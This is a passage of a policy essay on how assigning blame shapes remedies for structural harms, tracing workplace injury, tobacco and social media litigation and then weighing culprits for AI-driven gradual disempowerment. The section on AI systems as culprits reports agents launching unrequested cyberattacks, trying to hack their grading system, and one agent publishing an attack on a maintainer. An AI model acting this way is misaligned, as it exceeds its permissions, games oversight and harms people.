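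Ladreit also looked at people who said that robots or foreign competition had displaced them. When they read no explanation for the layoffs, they were more likely than others to support tariffs and limits on immigration. The difference disappeared among those who read that machines were the cause. This result comes from a subgroup and so needs confirmation, but it suggests that people are more likely to blame a scapegoat when a harm is unexplained, as Rothschild and colleagues' theory would predict.

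Other researchers have found that information about automation does little to change people's views on trade and immigration. The Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) describes three experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang. Making people more aware of workplace automation did not reduce their opposition to globalisation or increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs. Ladreit notes that Zhang's information did correct people's beliefs about the threat, so people can apparently accept a new cause without changing the remedy they want.

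Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, proposes that when technology threatens jobs, Americans try to protect workers by restricting foreigners instead, because they like technology. However, according to Ladreit's account of Wu's results, a story about automation did not change average support for restricting trade and immigration, because people's reactions differed by party. It did increase demand for limits on companies' use of new technology. Some partisans may therefore shift blame to foreigners, but this may not be the typical reaction.

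At least one experiment points the other way. A column that Naked Capitalism republished as *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) reports that fear of automation led workers to want higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union to protect their jobs, and preferred this to learning new skills or changing occupation. The experiment studied how workers perceived their own risk, which may explain why its results differ from Ladreit's, whose participants did not come to feel that their own jobs were in danger. If so, people can want a remedy for a harm without a culprit once they expect it to affect them.

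### Saying who gains

Feeling personally at risk from automation does not always make people more supportive of redistribution. In *Automation and the Future of Work*, Jeffrey told people in Britain how vulnerable they were to automation. As they felt more vulnerable, their support for redistribution stayed the same or fell. Support rose for several policies when Jeffrey added rhetoric that led people to see the resulting inequality as unfair, with the largest effects among the more educated. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Automation and the future of work* summarizes the rhetoric as the claim that the rich benefit from automation at the expense of workers.

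Jeffrey's experiment is better evidence than the Creekstown one that a story about other people's conduct can increase support for a remedy. But the rich in this story profit from automation, which does not mean they caused it. The rhetoric also suited the remedy unusually well, because redistribution takes money from the people who gained and gives it to those who lost. The same rhetoric might build less support for a remedy such as human review of important government decisions, which takes nothing from the rich in particular.

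A campaigner could make the same argument about gradual disempowerment without claiming that anyone planned it. The owners of AI systems would gain income and influence while most other people lost them, and that can be unfair even if the owners didn't intend it. Jeffrey's results do not show how much of the effect came from resentment of the rich and how much from sympathy for workers.

### Single cases and wider trends

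Creekstown and the General Motors article each concerned a single plant, whereas gradual disempowerment is a trend. Shanto Iyengar tested the effect of this difference in the television-news experiments he described in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991). He called a report episodic if it dealt with a particular person or event, and thematic if it dealt with general conditions, for instance through national statistics. Participants watched one kind of report or the other as part of a news broadcast, then said who was responsible for causing the problem and for solving it.

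Viewers tended to hold poor people responsible for poverty after watching episodic reports, and put more responsibility on society, including the government, after thematic ones. But they mostly blamed unemployment on economic conditions and government policy, whichever kind of report they had seen. Thematic reports may therefore change people's minds less about job losses than about poverty, because people already think of unemployment as a social problem.

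Later researchers tested whether the two kinds of report also affect support for policies. Kimberly Gross (2008) gave people arguments against mandatory minimum prison sentences. A version about one prisoner aroused more sympathy, but a version about the law's general effects was more persuasive overall. P. Sol Hart (2011) compared a message about what climate change does to one polar bear with a message about what it does to polar bears in general. People who read the general version showed more support for government action. These results are encouraging for people who want to describe a harm structurally, but they involve harms that are easy to picture, unlike a government's declining interest in its citizens.

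When Iyengar's viewers blamed individuals for poverty, they blamed the poor themselves. Coverage of wider trends may protect displaced workers from blame for not retraining, but it wouldn't necessarily protect AI companies. A viewer could hold society responsible for helping the workers and still blame a company for dismissing them.

### Experiments that name AI

Most of these experiments concerned factory machines, or automation in general. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) also asked about AI in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician, and a control group read none.

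An optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. A pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and a growing share of the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement combined the two, including the mention of tycoons.

In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But naming the tycoons does not seem to have directed people towards a particular remedy. All three statements slightly increased support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies, by similar amounts, even though the optimistic one blamed nobody. Support for a robot tax, though, was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the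 optimistic one.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of blame, because the pessimistic statement also contained a gloomier forecast and a different promise. A better test would compare two statements with the same forecast and promise, one blaming competition and the other blaming a company's greed.

Other recent experiments vary what people learn about AI, but not who is to blame. Battiston and colleagues describe one by Massimo Anelli and colleagues (2025), in which workers watched videos of language models doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that placed the arrival of "transformative AI" anywhere from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates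 made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but did not meaningfully change their support for government responses such as retraining.

People may even support a remedy without feeling threatened. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of the 1,041 British adults in their experiment use generative AI. They became more positive about the technology and did not feel at greater risk, yet they were more supportive of progressive social policy, which neither fear nor blame obviously explains.

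Battiston and colleagues also tested whether people would act on their opinions, which most of the other experiments did not. They offered participants a choice of three petitions on Change.org, one for each of the politician's positions. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign, although it had increased demand for intervention. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness by 3.0 and 3.5 points. Almost 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent did. The survey showed the link to the petitions only on its final screen, which may explain part of the gap.

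The effects on opinion also faded. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they no longer found differences in policy preferences between people who had read different statements. Political events may have masked the effects, since Trump had won the American presidential election and the German government had collapsed in the meantime. Still, legislation usually takes much longer than two months, and Di Tella and Rodrik, Chaudoin and Mangini, and Ladreit all recorded opinions right after participants had read a single article.

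Nobody in these experiments had to pay for the remedy they chose or persuade a legislature to adopt it. Participants also read only one explanation for the layoffs, whereas workers at a real plant would hear rival accounts from the company, the union and politicians.

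## How campaigners, politicians and courts give a harm a culprit

Politicians, campaigners and lawyers choose which causes to publicise, and many of them gain from naming a culprit. They often do this by recasting a structural harm, which means retelling it as the work of a culprit. Americans have recast workplace injury, smoking and the effects of social media, and each time the remedy differed from what the accusation seemed to call for.

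### Who gains from recasting

A culprit gives a campaign group's supporters an opponent to rally against. Lawyers who take a share of the damages need a defendant with money. State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, can announce a large settlement. These gains are hard to measure, but researchers have quantified what politicians gain from blame.

*Blameocracy* (Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini, 2026) studies causal rhetoric in 4.2 million tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2012 and 2023. Causal rhetoric is language that links something a political actor did, or might do, to an outcome. The paper classifies it as blame when the tone is negative and credit when it is positive. An insult with no causal claim, such as calling the president a liar, counts as neither, while a tweet saying that the president's policies have ruined the economy counts as blame.

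Bilotta and colleagues labelled a sample of tweets by hand and used it to train a language model, which labelled the rest. In an earlier version of the study, the sample had 3,958 tweets, and the model matched the human coders' labels on 83 per cent of the tweets held back for testing. The task is also hard for people, since three coders who labelled the same tweets agreed on only 67 per cent of them.

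About 16 per cent of the tweets assigned blame and 20 per cent claimed credit. The combined share rose from roughly a fifth at the start of the period to nearly half by the end. The earlier version, which used the word "merit" for credit, found that much of the rise came just after the 2016 presidential election and began with the Democrats, who had lost it. Politicians mostly blamed when in opposition and claimed credit when in power, and the parties switched roles when the presidency changed hands.

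To find out how much money blame brings in, Bilotta and colleagues matched the tweets with about 40 million donations of less than $1,000. Politicians may blame more in months when their donors are already angry, so simply comparing blame with donations could mislead. The researchers therefore used differences between counties in how many people had joined Twitter, which are partly due to the site's early spread after a 2007 festival in Texas. If blame on Twitter brings in money, then when a politician blames more in a given month, donations should rise more in counties with many Twitter users than in counties with few.

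When the share of blame in a politician's tweets rose by one standard deviation, revenue from small donations rose by about 2.6 per cent in a county with average Twitter use. The number of donors rose by about 1.6 per cent, so the average gift must have grown slightly. The same increase in credit raised revenue by only about 0.5 per cent, through larger gifts and with essentially no new donors. Donors at the ideological extremes responded well to blame and badly to credit, while moderates did the reverse.

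Blame may also win votes, at least briefly. Bilotta and colleagues used a survey on the 2020 House elections to compare people interviewed before and after days when all of their representative's tweets assigned blame. Support for the representative was 1 percentage point higher in the week after such a day, but the gain faded within two weeks. After days of only credit tweets, support was 0.6 points higher, which was not statistically significant. The two estimates are close and each could be off by nearly a point, so the donations are better evidence than the survey that blame helps politicians more than credit does.

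Negative tweets that made no causal claim brought no comparable gain in money or votes. Tweets that assigned blame also spread further, making up 15 per cent of the tweets with available retweet counts but receiving nearly 40 per cent of the retweets.

Claims of blame were rewarded more than claims of credit, but they were also less reliable. Bilotta and colleagues had a language model compare 413,836 blame and credit tweets about the economy with standard economic reasoning. Only about a tenth held up as written. Of the blaming claims, 44 per cent needed major qualifications, compared with 16 per cent of the claims of credit, though very few of either kind were indefensible.

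All these gains go to the politician who does the blaming, and the study did not measure whether the public came to support any remedy. It counts only blame aimed at political actors, so it would probably not count a tweet accusing an AI company. In most of the cases it measures, politicians blame the other party. A politician seeking the same gains from gradual disempowerment would therefore have a motive to blame the rival party for lost jobs, whoever was in office when firms automated.

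### Careless workers and dangerous workplaces

At the start of the twentieth century, American employers commonly blamed workplace injuries on the carelessness of the injured workers. The courts often sided with the employers. Injured workers could sue, but they usually lost if they had been careless, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if they had taken the job knowing it was dangerous.

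The lawyer Crystal Eastman investigated all 526 workplace deaths in the county that includes Pittsburgh in the year from July 1906. She used coroners' records and interviews with families and witnesses, and published the results as *Work-Accidents and the Law* in 1910. Employers had told her that nearly all accidents were the victims' own fault, but she found the victims at fault in only a minority of cases. She also argued that inattention often resulted from long shifts, heat, noise and the speed of the work. More than half of the families of married men who died had received $100 or less from the employer.

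Although Eastman had moved the blame from workers to employers, she wanted a law that made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault, not one that made careless employers easier to sue. As secretary of a New York State commission, she helped to draft a compensation law, passed in 1910, that did this for most injuries in dangerous trades. Injuries would become a cost of production, which would give employers a reason to prevent them.

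New York's highest court struck down the state's workers' compensation law in March 1911 because it made employers pay even when they had done nothing wrong. The next day a fire at the Triangle garment factory in Manhattan killed 146 people, some of them trapped behind a locked door. Prosecutors charged the two owners with manslaughter. The judge told the jury that it could convict only if the owners had known the door was locked at the time, and the jury acquitted them. The state nevertheless passed dozens of new factory laws, amended its constitution and adopted a second compensation law. By 1920 most other states had compensation laws too.

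The economic historians Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor studied why the states acted and found that many employers had come to favour compensation. Legislatures and courts had been weakening employers' old legal defences, which made lawsuits more expensive and harder to predict. Compensation replaced that risk with an insurance premium, and employers recovered part of the cost by paying lower wages to non-union workers. Blaming employers seems to have helped mainly by making the existing system worse for them.

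Under workers' compensation, workers generally gave up the right to sue in exchange for guaranteed payment, so a grossly negligent employer often owed no more than a careful one. The early laws also dealt mostly with sudden accidents and did little for workers whose lungs had filled with dust over twenty years, because nobody could name the day of the injury and several employers might have contributed to it. Gradual disempowerment would also have no identifiable date of injury and several possible contributors.

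### What the cigarette companies knew

Cigarette companies spent decades telling the public that the link between smoking and disease was unproven, and telling juries that smokers had known the risks and chosen to smoke. The argument to juries became stronger after American cigarette packets began to carry a health warning in 1966. From the 1950s to the mid-1990s, smokers and their families brought hundreds of lawsuits, and the companies paid no damages.

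This changed when evidence emerged of what the tobacco companies knew, after medical evidence had not been enough. In 1994, journalists and the researcher Stanton Glantz received papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson that a former paralegal had copied. In a 1963 memo, the company's chief lawyer had written that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was in the business of selling it. The heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress in April 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Lawsuits later forced the industry to release millions more pages.

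State governments then changed the victim in the story as well as the culprit. Starting with Mississippi in 1994, they sued to recover what they had spent on medical care for low-income smokers. Tobacco companies could argue that smokers had accepted the risk, but taxpayers had not agreed to pay for smokers' care.

In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising, and to finance a foundation that would discourage young people from smoking. They did not admit wrongdoing, and a federal judge ruled only in 2006 that they had deceived the public for decades.

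The foundation's "truth" campaign provides some of the best evidence on what a culprit adds to a public message. Older advertisements had mostly warned about disease, while "truth" attacked the industry. In one commercial from 2000, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside Philip Morris's headquarters to represent the number of Americans tobacco killed each day.

Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared areas of the country where the "truth" campaign had aired on television more often with areas where it had aired less. Smoking among American school students fell from 25.3 per cent in 1999 to 18.0 per cent in 2002, and in a 2005 paper they attributed about 22 per cent of that fall, or 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. In 2009 they estimated, from a survey that followed the same people over time, that the campaign had kept about 450,000 young people from starting to smoke by 2004.

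Philip Morris ran its own campaign in the same years, "Think. Don't Smoke", which blamed nobody. In 2002 Farrelly and colleagues reported that young people who remembered the "truth" advertisements thought worse of tobacco companies, while those who remembered the Philip Morris ones thought better of the companies and were, if anything, more open to smoking.

Naming a culprit doesn't fully explain these results. Young people weren't randomly assigned to the campaigns, and the "truth" advertisements were also faster, funnier and more factual than their rival. Most of the fall in smoking had other causes, including higher prices, which the companies had raised to pay for the settlement. The studies also measured whether teenagers smoked, and a campaign against automation would have no similar habit to discourage, because individuals can't stop their government from depending on AI revenue the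 way they can stop buying cigarettes.

The industry tried to limit the blame. The 1998 settlement barred the foundation from spending its education fund on the "vilification" of any company, and the cigarette maker Lorillard accused it of breaking this rule. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in 2006.

States spent only a small part of the money on preventing smoking. Because the payments depended on how many cigarettes the companies sold, states also gained a financial interest in continued sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a large verdict. More than thirty states supported the company's request for a smaller bond because they would lose their payments if it went bankrupt. A tax on AI revenue could give governments a similar interest in protecting the companies that pay it.

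### Social media as a badly designed product

Harm to young people from social media had no obvious culprit at first. Anxiety and poor sleep among teenagers have many possible causes, and several companies competed for their time. Much of the public argument was about parents who set no limits and users who posted cruel or dangerous things. American law also directed attention to users, because Section 230 protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post.

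Lawyers got round Section 230 by treating the apps as badly designed products. A company may not be responsible for a cruel message, but it decides to send notifications at night, show like counts and supply an endless feed. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) traces the states' investigation of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to newspaper reports that began with the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 and drew on the company's internal research. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta, alleging that it had deliberately designed features to addict children and had hidden this from the public.

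The Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, said that Meta chose to put "profits ahead of the wellbeing of young people" (GBH, 2026). This is intent in Stone's wide sense, because Meta was accused of pursuing teenagers' time despite knowing the harm that could follow, not of wanting them to be depressed.

Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued. Judges have selected some claims as test cases, or "bellwethers", to help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. The main results of 2026 are reported in Bansal's *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (2026), ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) and a statement by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026).

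| Month | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | New Mexico against Meta | Jury verdict and a $375 million penalty. In August the judge added $567 million and ordered safety measures |
| March | A woman of 20, known as K.G.M., against Meta and Google in Los Angeles | Jury verdict and $6 million in damages |
| May | First school-district test case in the federal courts | Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled |
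| August | States against Meta in Oakland, California | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion during the trial |
| September | Alabama against TikTok | Settlement of at least $100 million |
| October and November | Two teenagers against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap | All four companies settled on confidential terms |

The Los Angeles verdict is not final. The trial judge refused to overturn it, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports, and both companies have appealed. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta disputes the jury's finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. Designing a platform that way is closer to recklessness than to a wish to hurt anyone.

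The largest remedy so far is Meta's August settlement. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that it covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and that Texas reached a separate agreement worth more than $1 billion. Users under 18 will be limited to two hours a day, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts these restrictions. Meta must also hide like counts from them and pay for an independent auditor. The judge has approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta still denies wrongdoing (Fortune, 2026).

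The accusation had played down competition between platforms, but the settlement's terms address it. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports that Meta will pay $12 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar payments and restrictions. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that if other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Bonta called the harm "an industry-wide problem".

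Meta made much the same point. Platformer quotes Meta's open letter to TikTok and YouTube, which said of protecting teenagers that "we cannot do it alone". It compares Meta's position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by holding back while the other cooperates. A platform that restricts teenagers by itself may lose them to a rival. The states had won by treating Meta as the culprit, but they needed to change the whole industry's incentives to make the remedy work. Meta also gained, because its rivals now face pressure to accept the same costs.

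The settlement leaves much of Meta's business unchanged. Tech Brew's *The $1 trillion Meta trial that wasn't* argues that Meta avoided a drastic redesign and left much of the work to parents. An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) expects determined teenagers to get around the limits. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak. Even if Meta pays the full $17.1 billion over ten years, the payments will average less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue a year. Meta will still earn most of its money by selling its users' attention to advertisers, and adults can scroll for as long as before.

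### What the accusers had to prove

The three campaigns needed different evidence about the people they accused, and less of it than their language suggested.

| Harm | Strongest evidence against the culprit | Finding of fault behind the main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace injury | A count of deaths and their causes | None: the law paid regardless of fault |
| Tobacco | Memos about addiction and disease | None: the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing |
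| Social media | Internal research and records of design decisions | None in the states' case: Meta settled, after juries had ruled against it in two others |

Eastman had hardly any evidence about what employers wanted or privately knew, but her count showed that deaths were regular and often preventable, which was enough to discredit the story of the careless worker. In the trial of the Triangle factory owners, however, the law required proof of what the owners knew, and the prosecution failed.

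The tobacco and social media cases depended much more on documents, because the companies could blame the smoker for choosing to buy cigarettes or the teenager for choosing to open the app. Documents showing that a company had known of a danger and concealed it weakened that defence, since people can't freely accept a risk hidden from them.

Even then, the documents did more to frighten the companies than to prove what caused the harm. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor whom Bansal interviewed, thinks the social media companies have decent defences, because it is hard for a plaintiff to show that a specific feature harmed her. He thinks they settle even cases they might win, because a jury that dislikes them could award a huge sum. Sarah Gardner, a campaigner and longtime critic of Snap, believes the company settled in November to keep thousands of internal documents from the public.

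Settlements can therefore give an accuser a remedy without establishing that the accused caused the harm, or how much of it. They set no precedent, and the public may never learn whether a jury would have accepted the evidence. Carolina Rossini, another law professor whom Bansal interviewed, worries that they will also cut short the wider debate about how to hold platforms accountable.

All three campaigns also had identifiable victims, which a case about gradual disempowerment might lack. Eastman had the names of the dead, the states had hospital bills, and K.G.M. could describe her childhood to a jury.

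### Was blame necessary?

Blame came before the remedy in all three cases, but that doesn't show that the remedy depended on it. The order is partly due to how courts work, since a court can't impose a remedy until someone accuses a defendant by suing. A legislature can tax, insure or restrict something without accusing anyone.

Other countries have reached similar results with less dispute over fault. Germany introduced accident insurance for workers in 1884, largely because Bismarck's government hoped to draw them away from socialism. Britain banned most tobacco advertising by an act of Parliament in 2002, without first winning a settlement from the industry. Since December 2025, Australia has required the major social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, under a law passed before any of the American verdicts. Blame still played a part, since Australian ministers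 criticised the companies and British legislators knew what the American tobacco documents contained, but these cases show that a government can act without proving that a company was at fault.

Smoking was also falling long before the documents came out. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 25 per cent in the mid-1990s, after three decades of health warnings, taxes and restrictions on smoking in public places. The story of intent led to the states' money and the "truth" campaign, and it probably sped up the decline.

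Blame seems to matter most when legislators are stuck. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes the Meta settlement as a quick way to get protections for teenagers that lawmakers had long wanted but could not require. The state lawsuits against tobacco companies did something similar before 2009, when Congress first gave an agency clear power to regulate cigarettes. The threat of being blamed for workplace injuries made employers more willing to accept a law that did not depend on blame. In each case, the accusation made refusing a remedy more expensive for the people who could block it.

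These are three of the best-known successes, so a fair test would also include accusations that failed. In 2003 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit that blamed McDonald's for obesity among its young customers, and more than twenty states then passed laws to prevent similar suits. American cities began suing gun makers in the late 1990s, partly on the model of the tobacco cases. Congress responded in 2005 by giving the industry broad protection from lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with its products.

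## Possible culprits for gradual disempowerment and what each one distorts

Gradual disempowerment has no obvious defendant like Philip Morris or Meta, which the states sued. But in 2025 and 2026, people blamed other AI harms on developers, employers, China, governments and AI systems themselves, and a campaigner could blame any of them for gradual disempowerment too. Each culprit would call for a different remedy, and most of those remedies would leave much of the process running.

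### AI developers and their leaders

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI advertised its products as safe when they were harmful. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. The states also object that OpenAI rushed out new models with too little safety testing. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) quotes a charge of "willful, dangerous, reckless, and unlawful conduct".

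Accusing developers suggests penalties and stronger safeguards as the remedy. The accusation is correct that developers decide what to release, when to release it and what to tell the public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, accepts this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ...".

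But the states are mostly suing over harm to individual users. Their complaints include dependence on chatbots and damage to critical thinking, which touch on the cultural part of gradual disempowerment, but Bernard and Hendrix list no charge about lost jobs or lost tax revenue. A version of ChatGPT that satisfied all eight states would still do office work, and employers might adopt it faster because they trusted it more. The complaint about hurried releases also recasts a structural harm by presenting a race between several companies as one company's negligence.

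Amodei faces a different accusation, "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, used the term for a law Amodei proposed in November 2026. The law would require risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators inside AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs but the many businesses building small custom models could not.

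The argument about fixed costs is reasonable, since a $5 million audit is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but would ruin a firm with ten employees. The strength of this objection depends on whom the law would cover, because a law limited to the most capable models would spare most small firms. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, since people can download and alter them. Amodei may well gain from the plan, but it could still protect the public.

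The states blame OpenAI for too little caution and want more control over it, while Sacks blames Anthropic for seeking rules and wants fewer of them. Members of Congress are similarly divided. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes Democratic representative Ro Khanna, who says people can't trust billionaires to keep them safe, and Republican senator Bernie Moreno, who accuses Amodei of causing panic.

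### Employers that replace their staff

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because an AI voice system was handling routine calls. The staff's union took the bank to the national workplace tribunal, arguing that the number of calls was rising. In August the bank reversed the decision, admitted it had misjudged how many people it needed, and apologised.

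Blaming the employer worked quickly here. It also exposed a poor excuse, because neither technology nor competition had made the cuts unavoidable. But the union had a strong case because the voice system couldn't do all the work. Gradual disempowerment is about systems that can do all the work, and the union would have needed a different argument against one.

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff made a broader accusation in a report called *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*. With ChatGPT's help, they estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. One of the report's proposals was a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines.

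A robot tax suits gradual disempowerment better than a campaign to save 45 jobs, because it would also apply to competitors and would replace some of the revenue lost from wages. The case for the tax doesn't depend on the "war" in the title. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) observes that layoffs can come from impersonal market pressure, and the tax would cost an employer the same amount whether greed or competition drove the layoffs. It would still leave the state less dependent on its citizens.

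### China and the race to stay ahead

Americans who describe AI as a race usually mean a race against China. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal officials to challenge state AI laws. The stated reason was that the country was racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI and that American companies needed freedom from burdensome rules to win.

Competition between states is part of gradual disempowerment. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Yet he also proposes slowing development, controlling exports to China and trying to coordinate with its government, so one can fear China without supporting deregulation.

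The race story leaves out what happens inside the country that wins. If American companies stay ahead and automate most office work, the American government will still collect less tax from wages. Chinese officials can tell the same story about the United States, which gives each country a reason to hurry because the other is doing so.

Such stories may also make agreement harder. In *How national narratives drive AI policy*, Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) compare the United States, China and the European Union, and argue that conflicting national stories about the role of government create tensions that obstruct cooperation. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine discusses comparisons with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, and argues that the stories policymakers believe affect what they decide to regulate. Neither work can easily separate a story's effect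 from that of the commercial and military interests behind it. China and the United States can still cooperate on narrow matters. Amodei's November essay, for example, mentions White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Governments that fail to act

In September 2026 Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other industry leaders called for slower AI development, and the federal government became the culprit for not responding. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington. At the end of the month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

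Governments are in some ways the most appropriate culprit for gradual disempowerment, because they write the tax rules that make people expensive to employ, and they can bind all competitors by law, which no company can do. If governments are to blame, the remedy is to pass new laws or, if legislators won't, to elect different ones.

Blaming governments for not regulating AI tends to miss why they hold back. They want growth and military strength, and they hear from companies that promise both. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) blames both the president and the industry, calling Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation and warning readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A government that followed the companies' advice could pass strict rules about dangerous models and still do nothing about its own declining dependence on citizens.

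### AI systems as the culprit

In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. In his September essay, Amodei describes the agents as a fanatically devoted collective, with some sacrificing themselves for the group. The incident did little damage, but Amodei thinks more capable agents that behaved the same way could cause a catastrophe.

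Another agent, running on the open-source software OpenClaw, proposed a change to a programming project, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published an attack on the maintainer. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) tests a list of 20 conditions that make accountability impossible on this case and finds 17 of them. The agent had a humanlike identity, but the person who started it remained unknown, so the only identifiable actor was a piece of software.

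Blaming AI systems leads to technical remedies, such as better training, closer monitoring and reliable ways to shut a system down. These make sense for systems that disobey, but gradual disempowerment can happen even when every system does what it is told.

Courts can't do much with an AI culprit either. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that if AI systems could be defendants, the companies that profit from them might escape liability while victims pursued software with no assets. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) notes that after a failure, people are tempted to talk as if the model were the organisation. The paper says responsibility should stay with the people who decide how much authority a system gets, and that they should build it into the system before anything goes wrong.

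### Would another actor take over?

One way to compare these culprits is to ask whether, if one stopped, another actor would take its place and the process would continue. This replacement test is similar to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural harm. The table applies it to the chain in which automation reduces tax revenue, which in turn makes the state less responsive. The answers are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them.

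| Actor that stops | Likely replacement | Effect on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| One AI developer | Its competitors | A delay, longer if the developer was well ahead |
| One employer | Competitors that automate | Almost none beyond its own staff |
| China | None needed, since American companies also compete with each other | Continues, perhaps more slowly |
| One national government | None at home, though companies may move abroad | Could change considerably in that country |
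| One AI model | Another model | Almost none |

The effect of removing an actor depends on the actor's size. Withdrawing every model would stop the process, but withdrawing just one would change little. Voters can replace a president, though the successor then faces the same pressures, but nothing can replace the government as the body that sets taxes.

Amodei defends building AI by arguing that Anthropic can reduce the overall risk compared with a world in which it didn't exist, because competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. On this account, a company that is easy to replace as a supplier of AI may be harder to replace as an influence on other companies. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, and he concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, which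 slows the field only if other companies don't use the time to catch up.

### When the test excuses too much

The replacement test works best for actors that respond to incentives and worst for those that shape them. Imagine 100 insurers that each employ 1,000 claims clerks. An insurer that refuses to automate protects at most 1,000 jobs, and only until it loses its customers. A company that pays for a campaign to defeat a tax on automation affects every insurer's incentive to automate, and so affects all 100,000 jobs.

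That company may also be harder to replace. Automation is profitable for each insurer, so if one declined to automate, others still would. But defeating the tax benefits the whole industry, including firms that paid nothing towards the campaign, so each would prefer a rival to pay. If the largest donor withdrew, the others might not make up the difference.

The AI industry does spend money on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that favours national AI rules over state ones, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Curi reports that Bores accuses OpenAI of wanting to block states from regulating, while OpenAI says it has engaged with both parties and with legislatures across the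 country. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side of the argument, which suggests that AI companies are not interchangeable.

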